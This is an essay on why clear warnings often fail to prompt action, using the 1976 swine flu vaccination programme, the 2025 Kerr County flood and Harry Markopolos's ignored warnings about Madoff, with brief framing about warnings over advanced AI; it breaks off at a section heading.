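# Why clear warnings fail to prompt action, and what this implies for AI

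## What a clear warning is, and the steps between warning and action

A warning is a statement that harm is coming, addressed to people who might prevent or avoid it. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies, estimated that American authorities warn the public of some emergency at least once a day. People heed many of these warnings and ignore others, and occasionally an ignored warning turns out to have correctly predicted a catastrophe. Researchers who study disasters, intelligence services and human judgment have long asked why people ignore such warnings.

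Researchers, including some who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, warn that people could lose control of these systems, that criminals or governments could use them to do great harm, and that AI is improving faster than its safeguards. Nobody can yet know whether the most serious of these warnings will prove correct, so the record of earlier warnings is some of the best evidence of how people are likely to respond to them.

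A clear warning is a specific, evidence-backed statement of a coming harm that reaches someone able to act in time. The warner is the person or body that gives it. This definition excludes much of what people later call warnings. Many experts predicted a pandemic before 2020, but as the World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) points out, they did not specify how lethal it would be, how easily it would spread or roughly when it would come. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues for separating signs and indications from warnings. For example, a crack in a dam is a sign, and it becomes the basis of a warning when an engineer tells the dam's operator what it means.

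Giving the warning "in time" is the hardest condition to meet. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) compares predicting an attack by a state six months ahead with predicting it a few hours ahead. Six months ahead, many options are open, but the judgment is very difficult to make. It gets easier as the signs grow stronger, but by the last few hours few effective options remain.

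### Six steps, and an oak tree

For a warning to work, someone has to send it, and someone able to act has to receive it, believe it, give it priority over other business, act on it, and keep acting for as long as the danger lasts. If any step fails, the others are wasted.

Suppose a tree surgeon trimming a hedge notices a fungus at the base of the old oak next door. The fungus has rotted the roots, and she judges that a winter storm could bring the tree down on its owner's house.

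She may never send the warning. The owner is a stranger, she would seem to be looking for work if she knocked on the door, and she will look foolish if the oak stands for another thirty years. Experts also hesitate when far more is at stake. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, quotes the British professor Jonathan Ball on the early weeks of COVID-19. Ball thought afterwards that some scientists should perhaps have gone on the BBC to say that hundreds of thousands would die, but none of them had thought it constructive. An intelligence analyst faces a related choice between alerting a superior now and waiting until more is known. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat this choice as a decision problem in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*.

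Suppose she puts a note through the door. The owner might throw it out unread with the junk mail, or he might read it and take "could come down" to mean that a branch might drop some day. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a 50% probability, which some people interpret as near certainty and others as unlikely.

The tree's owner may understand the note perfectly and not believe it, because the woman who says the tree must go also fells trees for a living. Officials reason the same way. Meyer writes that they hear warnings from every side, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the person warning them stands to gain. Disbelief tends to produce delay, as when the owner asks his brother-in-law, who thinks the tree looks fine. Sorensen, in *Public Confidence in Local Management Officials*, found that people who distrust a source mostly carry on with their routine or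 look for more information. He found little support in disaster research for the idea that they do the opposite of what the source advises.

Or the owner may believe her but put the oak third on his list, behind a leaking roof and a car that has failed its inspection. Meyer observes that many experts are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for their advice to win priority. At the next step, the owner decides to fell the tree and applies for a permit, but no contractor is free before March, and the storm comes in January. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a family that decides to evacuate and then cannot find the pet.

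Finally, he may act but not keep it up. Instead of felling the oak, he has it braced with steel cables, which somebody must check every autumn. After three calm winters, he cancels the check. Mileti and Sorensen found the same lapse in organizations that run warning systems, where watchfulness fades because long periods pass without a need for a warning.

This list is a simplification. Mileti and Sorensen use a similar sequence for the public (hear, understand, believe, personalize, decide, respond) and add that people do not all follow it in order and can skip stages. The steps can also be hard to tell apart. Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who studies why leaders miss threats, gave an example from his own experience in the Harvard Gazette article *Seeing what leaders miss*. He was an expert witness for the US government in a lawsuit against the tobacco industry, and shortly before he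 was due to testify, he felt pressure from the government to weaken his written evidence. This vaguely bothered him, but he was busy and did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another witness had reported the same pressure, and he realized that it might have been witness tampering. He thinks such failures often fall "somewhere in the middle" between not noticing a problem and noticing it but not acting.

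Even so, the sequence explains how a warning can fail to prompt action without anyone behaving very badly. If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six succeed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 80% per step, the figure is 26%.

### When a warning deserves action

So far the owner has looked foolish at every turn, but he could have been right to leave the oak alone. That depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the harm will come, the loss *L* that a precaution would avert, and the cost *C* of the precaution. If he does nothing, he can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. If he acts, he pays *C* whatever happens. Precaution therefore pays when

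*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

This is the threshold rule, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives an example in which precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so a user of the forecast should act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 10%.

Suppose a tree surgeon says an oak has a 5% chance of falling this winter. Cutting it down costs $2,000, and if it fell it would do $60,000 of damage to the owner's house. The expected loss is 0.05 × $60,000 = $3,000, which is more than $2,000, so the owner should cut it down. If the oak could hit only a $10,000 workshop, the expected loss would be $500, and he would be right to ignore the same warning from the same expert. He would also be right to ignore it if the oak threatened the house but cutting it down required a crane and cost $5,000.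 If a child slept under the oak and he valued the loss at $5 million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it falling would justify spending $2,000, because the expected loss would be $5,000.

*L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. For $800 steel cables that prevent half of all falls, *L* is $30,000, so at a 5% chance of a fall the cables are worth $1,500. They would leave him $700 better off on average, while felling the tree would leave him $1,000 better off.

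The rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. Imagine 1,000 such oaks, each beside a $60,000 risk, each with a warning letter to its owner. For 100 of them the chance of a fall is 20%, for 300 it is 5% and for 600 it is 1%. If nobody acts, about 41 will fall. Here is what happens on average as owners lower the probability at which they act:

| Owners fell oaks with a chance of at least | Oaks felled | Falls prevented | Falls that still happen | Felled oaks that would have stood | Total cost |
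|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no felling) | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0 | $2.46 million |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 21 | 80 | $1.46 million |
| 5% | 400 | 35 | 6 | 365 | $1.16 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 41 | 0 | 959 | $2.00 million |

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if no one had acted. Lowering the threshold for action catches more falls but also produces more false alarms. The cheapest policy is to act when the risk of a fall reaches 5%, yet 365 of the 400 oaks felled under that policy, or 91%, would have stood. A warner can therefore be wrong nine times in ten and still be worth listening to every time, although each false alarm may reduce trust.

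The rule simplifies real decisions by treating costs and losses as if they fell on one person, when an oak in one garden can crush the house next door. It also requires a value for *p*, and nobody has a good one for an unprecedented threat. Meyer accepts that probabilities in foreign affairs can have a fragile and contested basis, but denies that this makes risk assessment futile or removes the need to weigh costs and benefits. That seems right, though it helps little when the possible loss is enormous and experts' estimates of *p* differ a hundredfold.

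### Why ignored warnings look so obvious afterwards

The history of ignored warnings needs careful reading, partly because readers know how it ended. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and others dealt with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting the outcome, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, based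 on the passage.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the experiment, and in all of them those who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed they had lost.

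In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not. The gap was 9.2 points, hardly smaller than in the first. In a third, students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of other students who did not, which is close to what a historian or a commission of inquiry does. The gap was 8.7 points.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), has a similar design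 and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may share a sample. But Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size in any one case is unknown. Helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might help, which is a reason to trust documents from before a disaster over memories from after it.

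Fischhoff took part of the idea from a book about Pearl Harbor, as he explains in *Hindsight bias*, in his *Judgment and Decision Making*. Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 came as a complete surprise, although American intelligence could read Japanese codes. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained this by distinguishing signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the far more numerous clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, the noise included intelligence that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier alarms that had come to nothing. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

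Noise may not be the whole explanation. In a CIA article also titled *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge emphasized national stereotypes and wishful thinking, which would have done damage even if the signals had been free of noise. Either way, Washington mostly had a collection of signs rather than a clear warning, which would have named Hawaii.

### The warnings that nobody remembers

The other difficulty is selection. Suppose the owners of the 1,000 oaks all follow the threshold rule, so the 600 trees with a 1% chance stay up. Six of them fall on houses. A reporter visits the six owners, finds that each had a letter from a tree surgeon, and writes a story about people who ignored a written warning. The story is accurate, but none of the six made a mistake. The story leaves out the 594 owners who ignored the same letter and whose houses were not hit. It also leaves out the 35 houses that felling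 saved, because nobody can tell which they were.

People compile lists of ignored warnings by starting from a disaster and searching backwards for someone who predicted it. Meyer finds that research on intelligence and foreign policy concentrates on under-reaction, although over-reaction can harm citizens just as much and nobody knows which is more common. His examples of over-reaction include the response to the 2010 Icelandic ash cloud and the 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction. Someone who studies only failures to act will recommend more warnings and faster responses. Meyer expects that advice to lead to damaging over-reaction and eventually to paralysis, as warnings exceed the capacity to respond.

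Some of the ignored warnings were also weaker than later accounts suggest. According to Meyer, the early warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which writers often describe as plentiful and of high quality, lacked specificity and credibility or did not qualify as warnings at all.

By Meyer's test, people under-reacted if they failed to act early or decisively enough given the knowledge and means they had at the time. Besides a warning letter, showing this requires evidence of how probable the harm should have looked to the letter's reader and what that reader would have had to give up to act on it.

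## The 1976 swine flu programme and the 2025 Texas flood: the cost of acting before harm is visible

In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. Between 2016 and 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, repeatedly discussed a flood warning system but did not build it. In July 2025, flash floods killed more than 100 people in the surrounding Hill Country. In both cases, officials had to decide whether to pay for protection before anyone could see the harm.

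### A warning that reached the president

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training center in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, found swine flu in his sample and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses interviews and official files to reconstruct what followed.

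Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing from person to person. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 could have any immunity. But investigators looked for the virus in nearby towns, in other Army camps and abroad, and could trace every human case they found to pigs.

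The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they kept their estimates to themselves. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo calling a pandemic a "strong possibility" and proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine.

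The warning became more severe as it moved up through the government. David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year, a prediction no adviser had made. Mathews thought the decision was inevitable as soon as he heard that the probability was "unknown." He said later that if the pandemic came, no politician could tell voters that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to spend money on.

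President Gerald Ford's aides told him he could not win. If there was no pandemic, people would remember their sore arms, and if there was one, nothing he had done would seem enough. One aide also thought Ford could not refuse because Sencer's memo would leak, and called the memo "a gun to our head." On March 24, Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. Alexander was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence, which one of the experts later regretted. The same afternoon, he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child."

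Vaccination began on October 1, after insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had agreed that people claiming injury could sue the government instead. More than 40 million people were vaccinated in the next eleven weeks. In November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, and other cases soon followed. The surveillance study *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* counted 1,098 people nationwide who developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. It estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in total.

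That risk would have been worth taking during a pandemic. But by December doctors had found only one new case of swine flu, in Concordia, Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs, so there was no benefit to justify even a tiny risk. The government halted the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination.

Two months later, Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the new Carter administration, removed Sencer. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, officials thought Sencer had run the CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. The news broke during a public meeting on flu vaccine, where reporters could see the two men talking by the wall. Nearly everyone concluded that Califano had just fired Sencer over swine flu.

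### Wrong or unlucky?

The advisers' odds implied an 80% to 98% chance that no pandemic would come, so Ford was not unlucky when none did. The outcome does not prove him wrong either, because under the threshold rule a precaution can be worth taking even when it will probably be unnecessary. If the probability is 20%, spending $135 million is worthwhile if it averts a loss of more than $675 million. At 2%, the loss has to exceed $6.75 billion.

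Those odds were for a pandemic of any kind, and few of the advisers expected one as severe as 1918. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading, and a spreading virus had a 2% chance of being as deadly as the 1918 one, the odds of a second 1918 were one in 2,500. To be justified by that danger alone, the program would have had to avert a loss of more than $337 billion if such a pandemic came. A milder pandemic would also have killed people, so the true threshold lies somewhere between that figure and the one for a pandemic of any kind, but the officials never did this arithmetic.

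In *The Swine Influenza Decision* (1976), Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best policy. A program for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. In a Gallup poll in August 1976, 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, but only about a fifth of the population was.

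Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's main mistake was to tie the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to inject everybody. The government had to order the vaccine quickly to have it by winter, but it did not have to decide in March to inject everybody. It could have made the vaccine, stored it, and specified what evidence would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

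Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and they feared that air travelers would spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could respond. The argument was serious, since even the skeptics in state governments who later said they could have moved fast meant within two months, a long time in an epidemic. The World Health Organization chose to wait and see, but *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) traces that choice to the limits of what its member states could do, so the choice is weak evidence that waiting was wiser.

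Still, the failure to answer Alexander's question did harm regardless of how fast the virus might spread. In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Most specialists now thought a pandemic less likely with every week that passed without a case. But Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Ford had no estimate that could be revised down, so he continued the programme.

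Sencer defended the program thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar argue that when people could die, it is better to err by doing too much than too little, though they grant that the decision to start injecting people deserves serious debate. Neither account is impartial, since Sencer was defending his own decision, while Neustadt and Fineberg wrote at Califano's request and with hindsight, as they acknowledge. Neustadt and Fineberg's central criticism still holds, because Alexander had raised it in March, before anyone knew the outcome. Making the vaccine was a reasonable bet, but on the evidence of the time it was a mistake to commit the country to using it without agreeing on what would justify stopping.

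### The system that Kerr County did not buy

Kerr County lies along the Guadalupe River in an area known as Flash Flood Alley. In 1987, a flood there swept away a bus evacuating a summer camp, and ten teenagers died. At a meeting in March 2016, a county commissioner called the area one of the most flood-prone in Texas, and the county's emergency coordinator complained that the existing system only flashed a light at river crossings. The Texas Tribune (2025) found that the commissioners discussed flood warning projects nearly two dozen times from then on.

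In 2017, the county applied for a federal grant of $731,413 towards a $976,000 system. The state agency that distributes the money rejected the application because the county had no current plan for reducing hazards. The county applied again in 2018, when the project cost about $925,000, of which the county would have paid $231,000, according to Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025). This time the state put counties that Hurricane Harvey had flooded in 2017 ahead of Kerr County, which was likely to flood in the future.

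In 2021, the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic aid, which it could have used for flood warnings, although it is unclear whether the commissioners knew this. They spent $7 million on emergency radios and more than $1 million on pay for sheriff's employees, and built a walking path. Of the 180 residents who answered a survey about the money, 42% wanted to send it back.

The last chance came in 2024, when the local river authority applied to a state flood fund. The state offered a $50,000 grant and an interest-free loan for the other $950,000. Officials doubted that they could repay the loan and declined the offer. Over the loan's 30 years, repayments would have been about $32,000 a year, or 60 cents for each of the county's 53,000 residents. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2025) found that at least 90 local governments had turned down money from the same fund, many because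 the grants covered so little of the cost.

That October, local officials told the Federal Emergency Management Agency that a flood in the next year was "likely" and that a warning system would cost less than $1 million, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Before Tragedy, Texas Repeatedly Rejected Pleas for Flood Alarm Funding*. MPR News (2025) put the cost at 1.5% of the county's annual budget, about what the county spends on courthouse security every two years.

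In the early hours of July 4, 2025, the river rose more than 32 feet. By late July, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported more than 130 deaths across Central Texas. The dead included 25 campers and two counselors from Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the river. The day after the flood, the county's top official said there were no sirens because "the public reeled at the cost."

Nobody knows how many people the system would have saved. The 2017 proposal listed sirens only as a possibility. The 2018 version would have measured high water at ten river crossings and sent the readings to local agencies, which could then have built a website, but a website would have done little for children asleep in cabins. Alerts also work only if people act on them. Raymond Howard, a city council member in the county, ignored the first two alerts on his phone before he got up and knocked on his neighbors' doors.

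The state's inquiry also found failures that a siren could not have fixed. *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) describes the 115-page report that two investigators gave the legislature in June 2026. They found that the camp had received weather alerts the day before, but had no written emergency plan that met state requirements and had not assigned its counselors any duties in an evacuation. They also found lapses in communication between state and local authorities. Lawmakers replied that they had already passed laws to fix every deficiency except the counselors' inability to reach the camp's owners during the flood. On development along rivers, however, *Why do so many Texans live in flood zones?* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that lawmakers had repeatedly failed to take steps that could have protected people in flood-prone areas, and that the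 area had flooded again.

Even with these doubts, the system looks worth buying given what officials knew in 2016. Suppose they had expected a flood as deadly as the 1987 flood about once every 30 years, and had expected a $1 million system to last 20 years and halve the deaths. On average, it would have saved 3.3 lives at about $300,000 each. Running costs would raise that figure, but US safety regulations often cost millions of dollars per life saved.

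### Why prevention is hard to pay for

Under the same assumptions, a sensible official might still decide not to buy the system, because the cost is certain, comes before any benefit, and is visible to everyone. In the year of the purchase, taxes go up or the sheriff's staff go without a raise, and someone complains at the next meeting.

If a deadly flood comes on average once in 30 years, there is an 87% chance that none will come during a four-year term. An official who buys a flood warning system will therefore probably face voters having spent public money on equipment that has not yet helped anyone.

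Now suppose that the flood does come, and the warning system works. Campers climb a hill in the dark and go home the next day. Perhaps two people die instead of ten, but the eight who were saved never find out, because nobody can tell them apart from the hundreds who would have survived anyway. If there is no system, the public sees the names and photographs of the dead, and politicians rush to help. After the 2025 flood, Texas lawmakers created a $50 million fund for sirens, which Kerr County has to apply for like everyone else.

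The events of 1976 complicate this account, because Mathews and Ford feared blame for inaction more than blame for wasting money. One reason was that the harm was easy to picture. Cooper had heard about the 1918 flu from his father, and Mathews was handing out copies of a new history of it. The other was that Sencer's memo gave Ford a single decision and a deadline, so a refusal would have been visible. Kerr County never had to refuse so openly, because it could apply for a grant, fail to get it, and wait for the next one.

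### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters make this problem worse comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra compared county-level results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disasters and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Doubling it before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. The study found no detectable reward for spending on preparedness.

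Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. If that is even roughly right, governments were neglecting an excellent investment because it won them no votes. The figure is an average across places that did not receive the money at random, so it is weak evidence of what any particular siren is worth.

The voting result may mean that voters don't care about preparedness, or that they care but never notice it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) support the second explanation. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on their work, legislators typically assume, mistakenly, that the public prefers relief. If so, a politician could win votes by telling people about preparations they would otherwise never see.

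Kerr County is a reason for some caution about that. Harvey Hilderbran, who used to represent the county in the Texas House, told the Tribune that "generally everybody's for doing something" until they get to the details of paying for it. County officials had heard complaints about taxes for years.

### When nothing happens

Prevention can look like waste even when it has worked. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years, and by common estimates hundreds of billions of dollars, finding and correcting the fault. On January 1, 2000, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Critics pointed out that countries which had spent far less also escaped serious trouble. Defenders answered that those countries had fewer computers and used software that others had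 already repaired. Some of the money was surely wasted, but the quiet New Year's Day could not show how much, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary.

The CDC faced a similar problem after 1976, though it had not prevented anything. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence." Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new, and thought Sencer could have limited the damage by being candid about the odds. He could have said in March that the pandemic would probably not come, that the vaccine was insurance, and that injections would start only after a second outbreak. With one case in Missouri, the government would then have injected nobody and ended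 the winter with about $100 million of unused vaccine, which the newspapers might well have called a fiasco too.

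## Harry Markopolos and the Madoff fraud: why a correct warner is not believed

Five times between 2000 and 2008, a Boston financial analyst named Harry Markopolos warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Madoff was a respected New York stockbroker who also managed billions of dollars for investors. In December 2008, he confessed that this investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Senators put its size at $50 billion, including years of invented profits.

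The Cassandra problem is that people do not believe a correct warner, for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. It is named after the Trojan princess whom Apollo gave the power to see the future and then cursed so that nobody would believe her. Markopolos is a well-documented example because the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out how the agency had missed the Madoff fraud. Kotz (2009) summarized the resulting report, which runs to more than 450 pages, for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*.

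### Five warnings

Markopolos first looked at Madoff because his employer, Rampart Investment Management, wanted him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could compete for some of the same clients. Markopolos (2009) told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* that he suspected a fraud within five minutes.

Madoff said that he bought 30 to 35 large stocks and used options on a stock index to limit both his gains and his losses. The returns on such a portfolio should still partly follow the market. Markopolos expected a correlation of 30% to 60% with the S&P 500, and found 6%. Madoff reported losses in only three of 87 months, while the index fell in 28. There were also too few index options for anyone to run the strategy on Madoff's scale. After less than four hours' work, Markopolos was sure that Madoff was a fraud, but did not know whether he was running a Ponzi scheme or front-running,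 which means trading just ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes they cause.

In May 2000, Markopolos took an eight-page analysis to the SEC's Boston office. Ed Manion, a former trader on the staff, had arranged for him to meet the regional head of enforcement, who by Markopolos's account understood none of the analysis. Markopolos submitted it again in 2001 (in October by his account, in March by Kotz's) with five more pages. The New York office, which was responsible for Madoff, never contacted him.

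His case grew stronger on a trip to Europe in 2002, when he met 14 banks and investment funds that all boasted of special access to Madoff, who was supposedly closed to new investors. A front-runner would not want more money, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch, but a Ponzi scheme always needs more. In 2005, a colleague learned that Madoff was trying to borrow from a large European bank.

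Markopolos set all this out in a memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud." It ran to 21 pages and listed 29 red flags, according to CNNMoney. He rated a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and front-running unlikely. In October 2005, he spent several hours with Mike Garrity, a branch chief in the Boston office, going back to the whiteboard until Garrity understood the scheme. The Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), a hearing transcript, shows that the Boston office took the memo seriously. The head of the office took the extraordinary step of emailing his counterpart in New York directly, and a few weeks later Boston checked that someone had been assigned the case.

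This time the New York office did investigate. Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief there, and her team requested documents and interviewed staff of Fairfield Greenwich, the largest of the "feeder funds" that collected money for Madoff. In May 2006, they questioned Madoff under oath. Kotz found that they caught him in lies almost immediately but accepted his explanations. When an industry regulator reported that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, they did not follow up. They drafted a letter asking for records from the European firms that supposedly traded with him, but decided not to send it. In the end, they had Madoff register as an investment adviser. In the November 2007 memo that closed the case, they wrote that they had found no evidence of fraud.

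Markopolos tried twice more. In June 2007, he emailed Cheung the marketing documents of a new fund that would let investors borrow to triple their stake in Madoff, which suggested that Madoff was short of cash. In April 2008, he sent a 32-page version of his memo to the SEC's director of risk assessment, phoned a few times without getting through, and gave up. That December, investors hit by the financial crisis asked Madoff for more money than he had.

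### Why New York did not believe him

The most defensible reason to doubt Markopolos was that the SEC had just examined Madoff. Peter Lamore, an examiner who had recently been inside Madoff's firm, joined Cheung's team. He and his colleague Nee discussed the memo by email within days of its arrival (Lamore and Nee, 2005, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*). Lamore admitted that messages from Boston had left him "a bit spooked," but after reading the memo he felt "much better that he [Markopolos] is incorrect." Nee thought there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely. Another examiner said that Madoff traded in Europe and that Markopolos did not know this.

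The *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, argues that she was right to rely on colleagues who had been on site. It was reasonable to give their opinion weight, but they had been looking for front-running, and nobody had confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent party. The account of trading in Europe came from Madoff himself, so Cheung was in effect relying on his word to assess an accusation against him.

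Lamore also wrote that Markopolos wanted "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud." There were some grounds for this suspicion. Markopolos's covering note mentioned the SEC's bounty for informants, and Cheung had once received a tip from a short-seller, a trader who profits when a share price falls, that she later found baseless. A week before Markopolos went to Boston, he had also emailed his friends a list of "Possible Madoff Plays for your Personal Accounts." Cheung's lawyers cite this list from emails that Markopolos released after the fraud came out.

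However, the bounty covered only insider trading, as Markopolos pointed out in the same note. He might have collected it for front-running but not for a Ponzi scheme, so if he had been after the bounty, he would have argued for front-running, which he called unlikely. He had also left Rampart the year before. More importantly, motive matters most when a person's word is the only evidence, and Markopolos had worked from marketing documents and published market data that anyone could check. Madoff and Fairfield Greenwich had far more money at stake than he did, yet the investigators accepted assurances from both. When critics accuse AI companies of warning about AI out of self-interest, it likewise matters whether the evidence can be checked independently.

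Congress has since decided it wants informants with a financial motive. They can now receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a large case. The old program had paid only seven rewards, totaling $159,537, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

Markopolos's manner made things worse. In the memo, excerpted in *Letter to SEC in 2005* (Skinner, 2008), he wrote that very few people in the world had the mathematical background to manage such products, "but I am one of them." According to Cheung's lawyers, he showed disappointment that she was a lawyer, and within a month of the referral he threatened to go to the *Wall Street Journal*. Altucher's *How to Discover the Secrets in Life* reports that R.P. Eddy, who interviewed Markopolos for a book, thinks the SEC ignored him because it found him obnoxious.

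The threat was a good reason to tell him nothing confidential, but neither it nor his arrogance made his arithmetic less likely to be right. The hostility still did damage by ending the conversation. The calls to Cheung humiliated Markopolos so much that he switched to email, and Kotz found that her team rebuffed his offers of more evidence. Nobody in New York got the several hours of explanation at a whiteboard that Garrity had needed to understand the scheme.

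He also lacked standing, as did some of the Israeli analysts who warned of a Hamas attack before October 2023. He had never worked for Madoff or invested with him, and Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the enforcement staff immediately discounted the complaint because he was not an insider. Kotz's office asked the staff what else he could have provided, short of a confession from Madoff. Cheung's lawyers rightly reply that the witnesses Markopolos suggested could have offered only opinions, and a case in court needs facts. But the SEC was deciding whether to look for facts, and it had legal powers to obtain them that Markopolos lacked.

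Madoff had plenty of standing. He told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's summary of the report, adds that a senior examiner reminded a junior one how powerful and well connected he was. People could not believe that Madoff would commit fraud, and Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of pressure from senior officials.

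At first, Madoff's reputation was fair evidence of his honesty, since a man with a profitable legal business has less reason to steal. It should have counted for less each time the SEC staff caught him in a contradiction. His reputation also rested partly on the SEC's own failures, because he told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him. One hedge fund investor told Kotz he had been certain that Madoff was honest because he had read Markopolos's complaint and assumed the SEC would have checked it.

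Finally, the people judging the memo could not follow it. None of the lawyers in Cheung's branch was a trading expert, and when they asked the SEC's economists for help, the economists were slow and not much use. Instead of disbelieving the memo, the lawyers should have found someone else who could follow it. The mathematics may not have mattered much anyway, since Kotz agreed with a senator that one phone call or letter to the bodies that record trades would have exposed the fraud. When Kotz's staff compared such records with Madoff's customer statements, they saw at once that Madoff was not making the trades he claimed.

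Under the threshold rule, the SEC needed little confidence in Markopolos to justify investigating Madoff. Suppose a proper check would have cost $100,000 in staff time and, if Madoff was a fraud, prevented $1 billion in further losses. The check was then worth making if the chance that Markopolos was right exceeded one in 10,000. The SEC received thousands of tips a year and could not spend $100,000 on each. But few of those tips can have concerned a manager who held more than $5 billion from a single fund, and fewer still had already convinced one of the SEC's own offices.

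### A score for Cassandras

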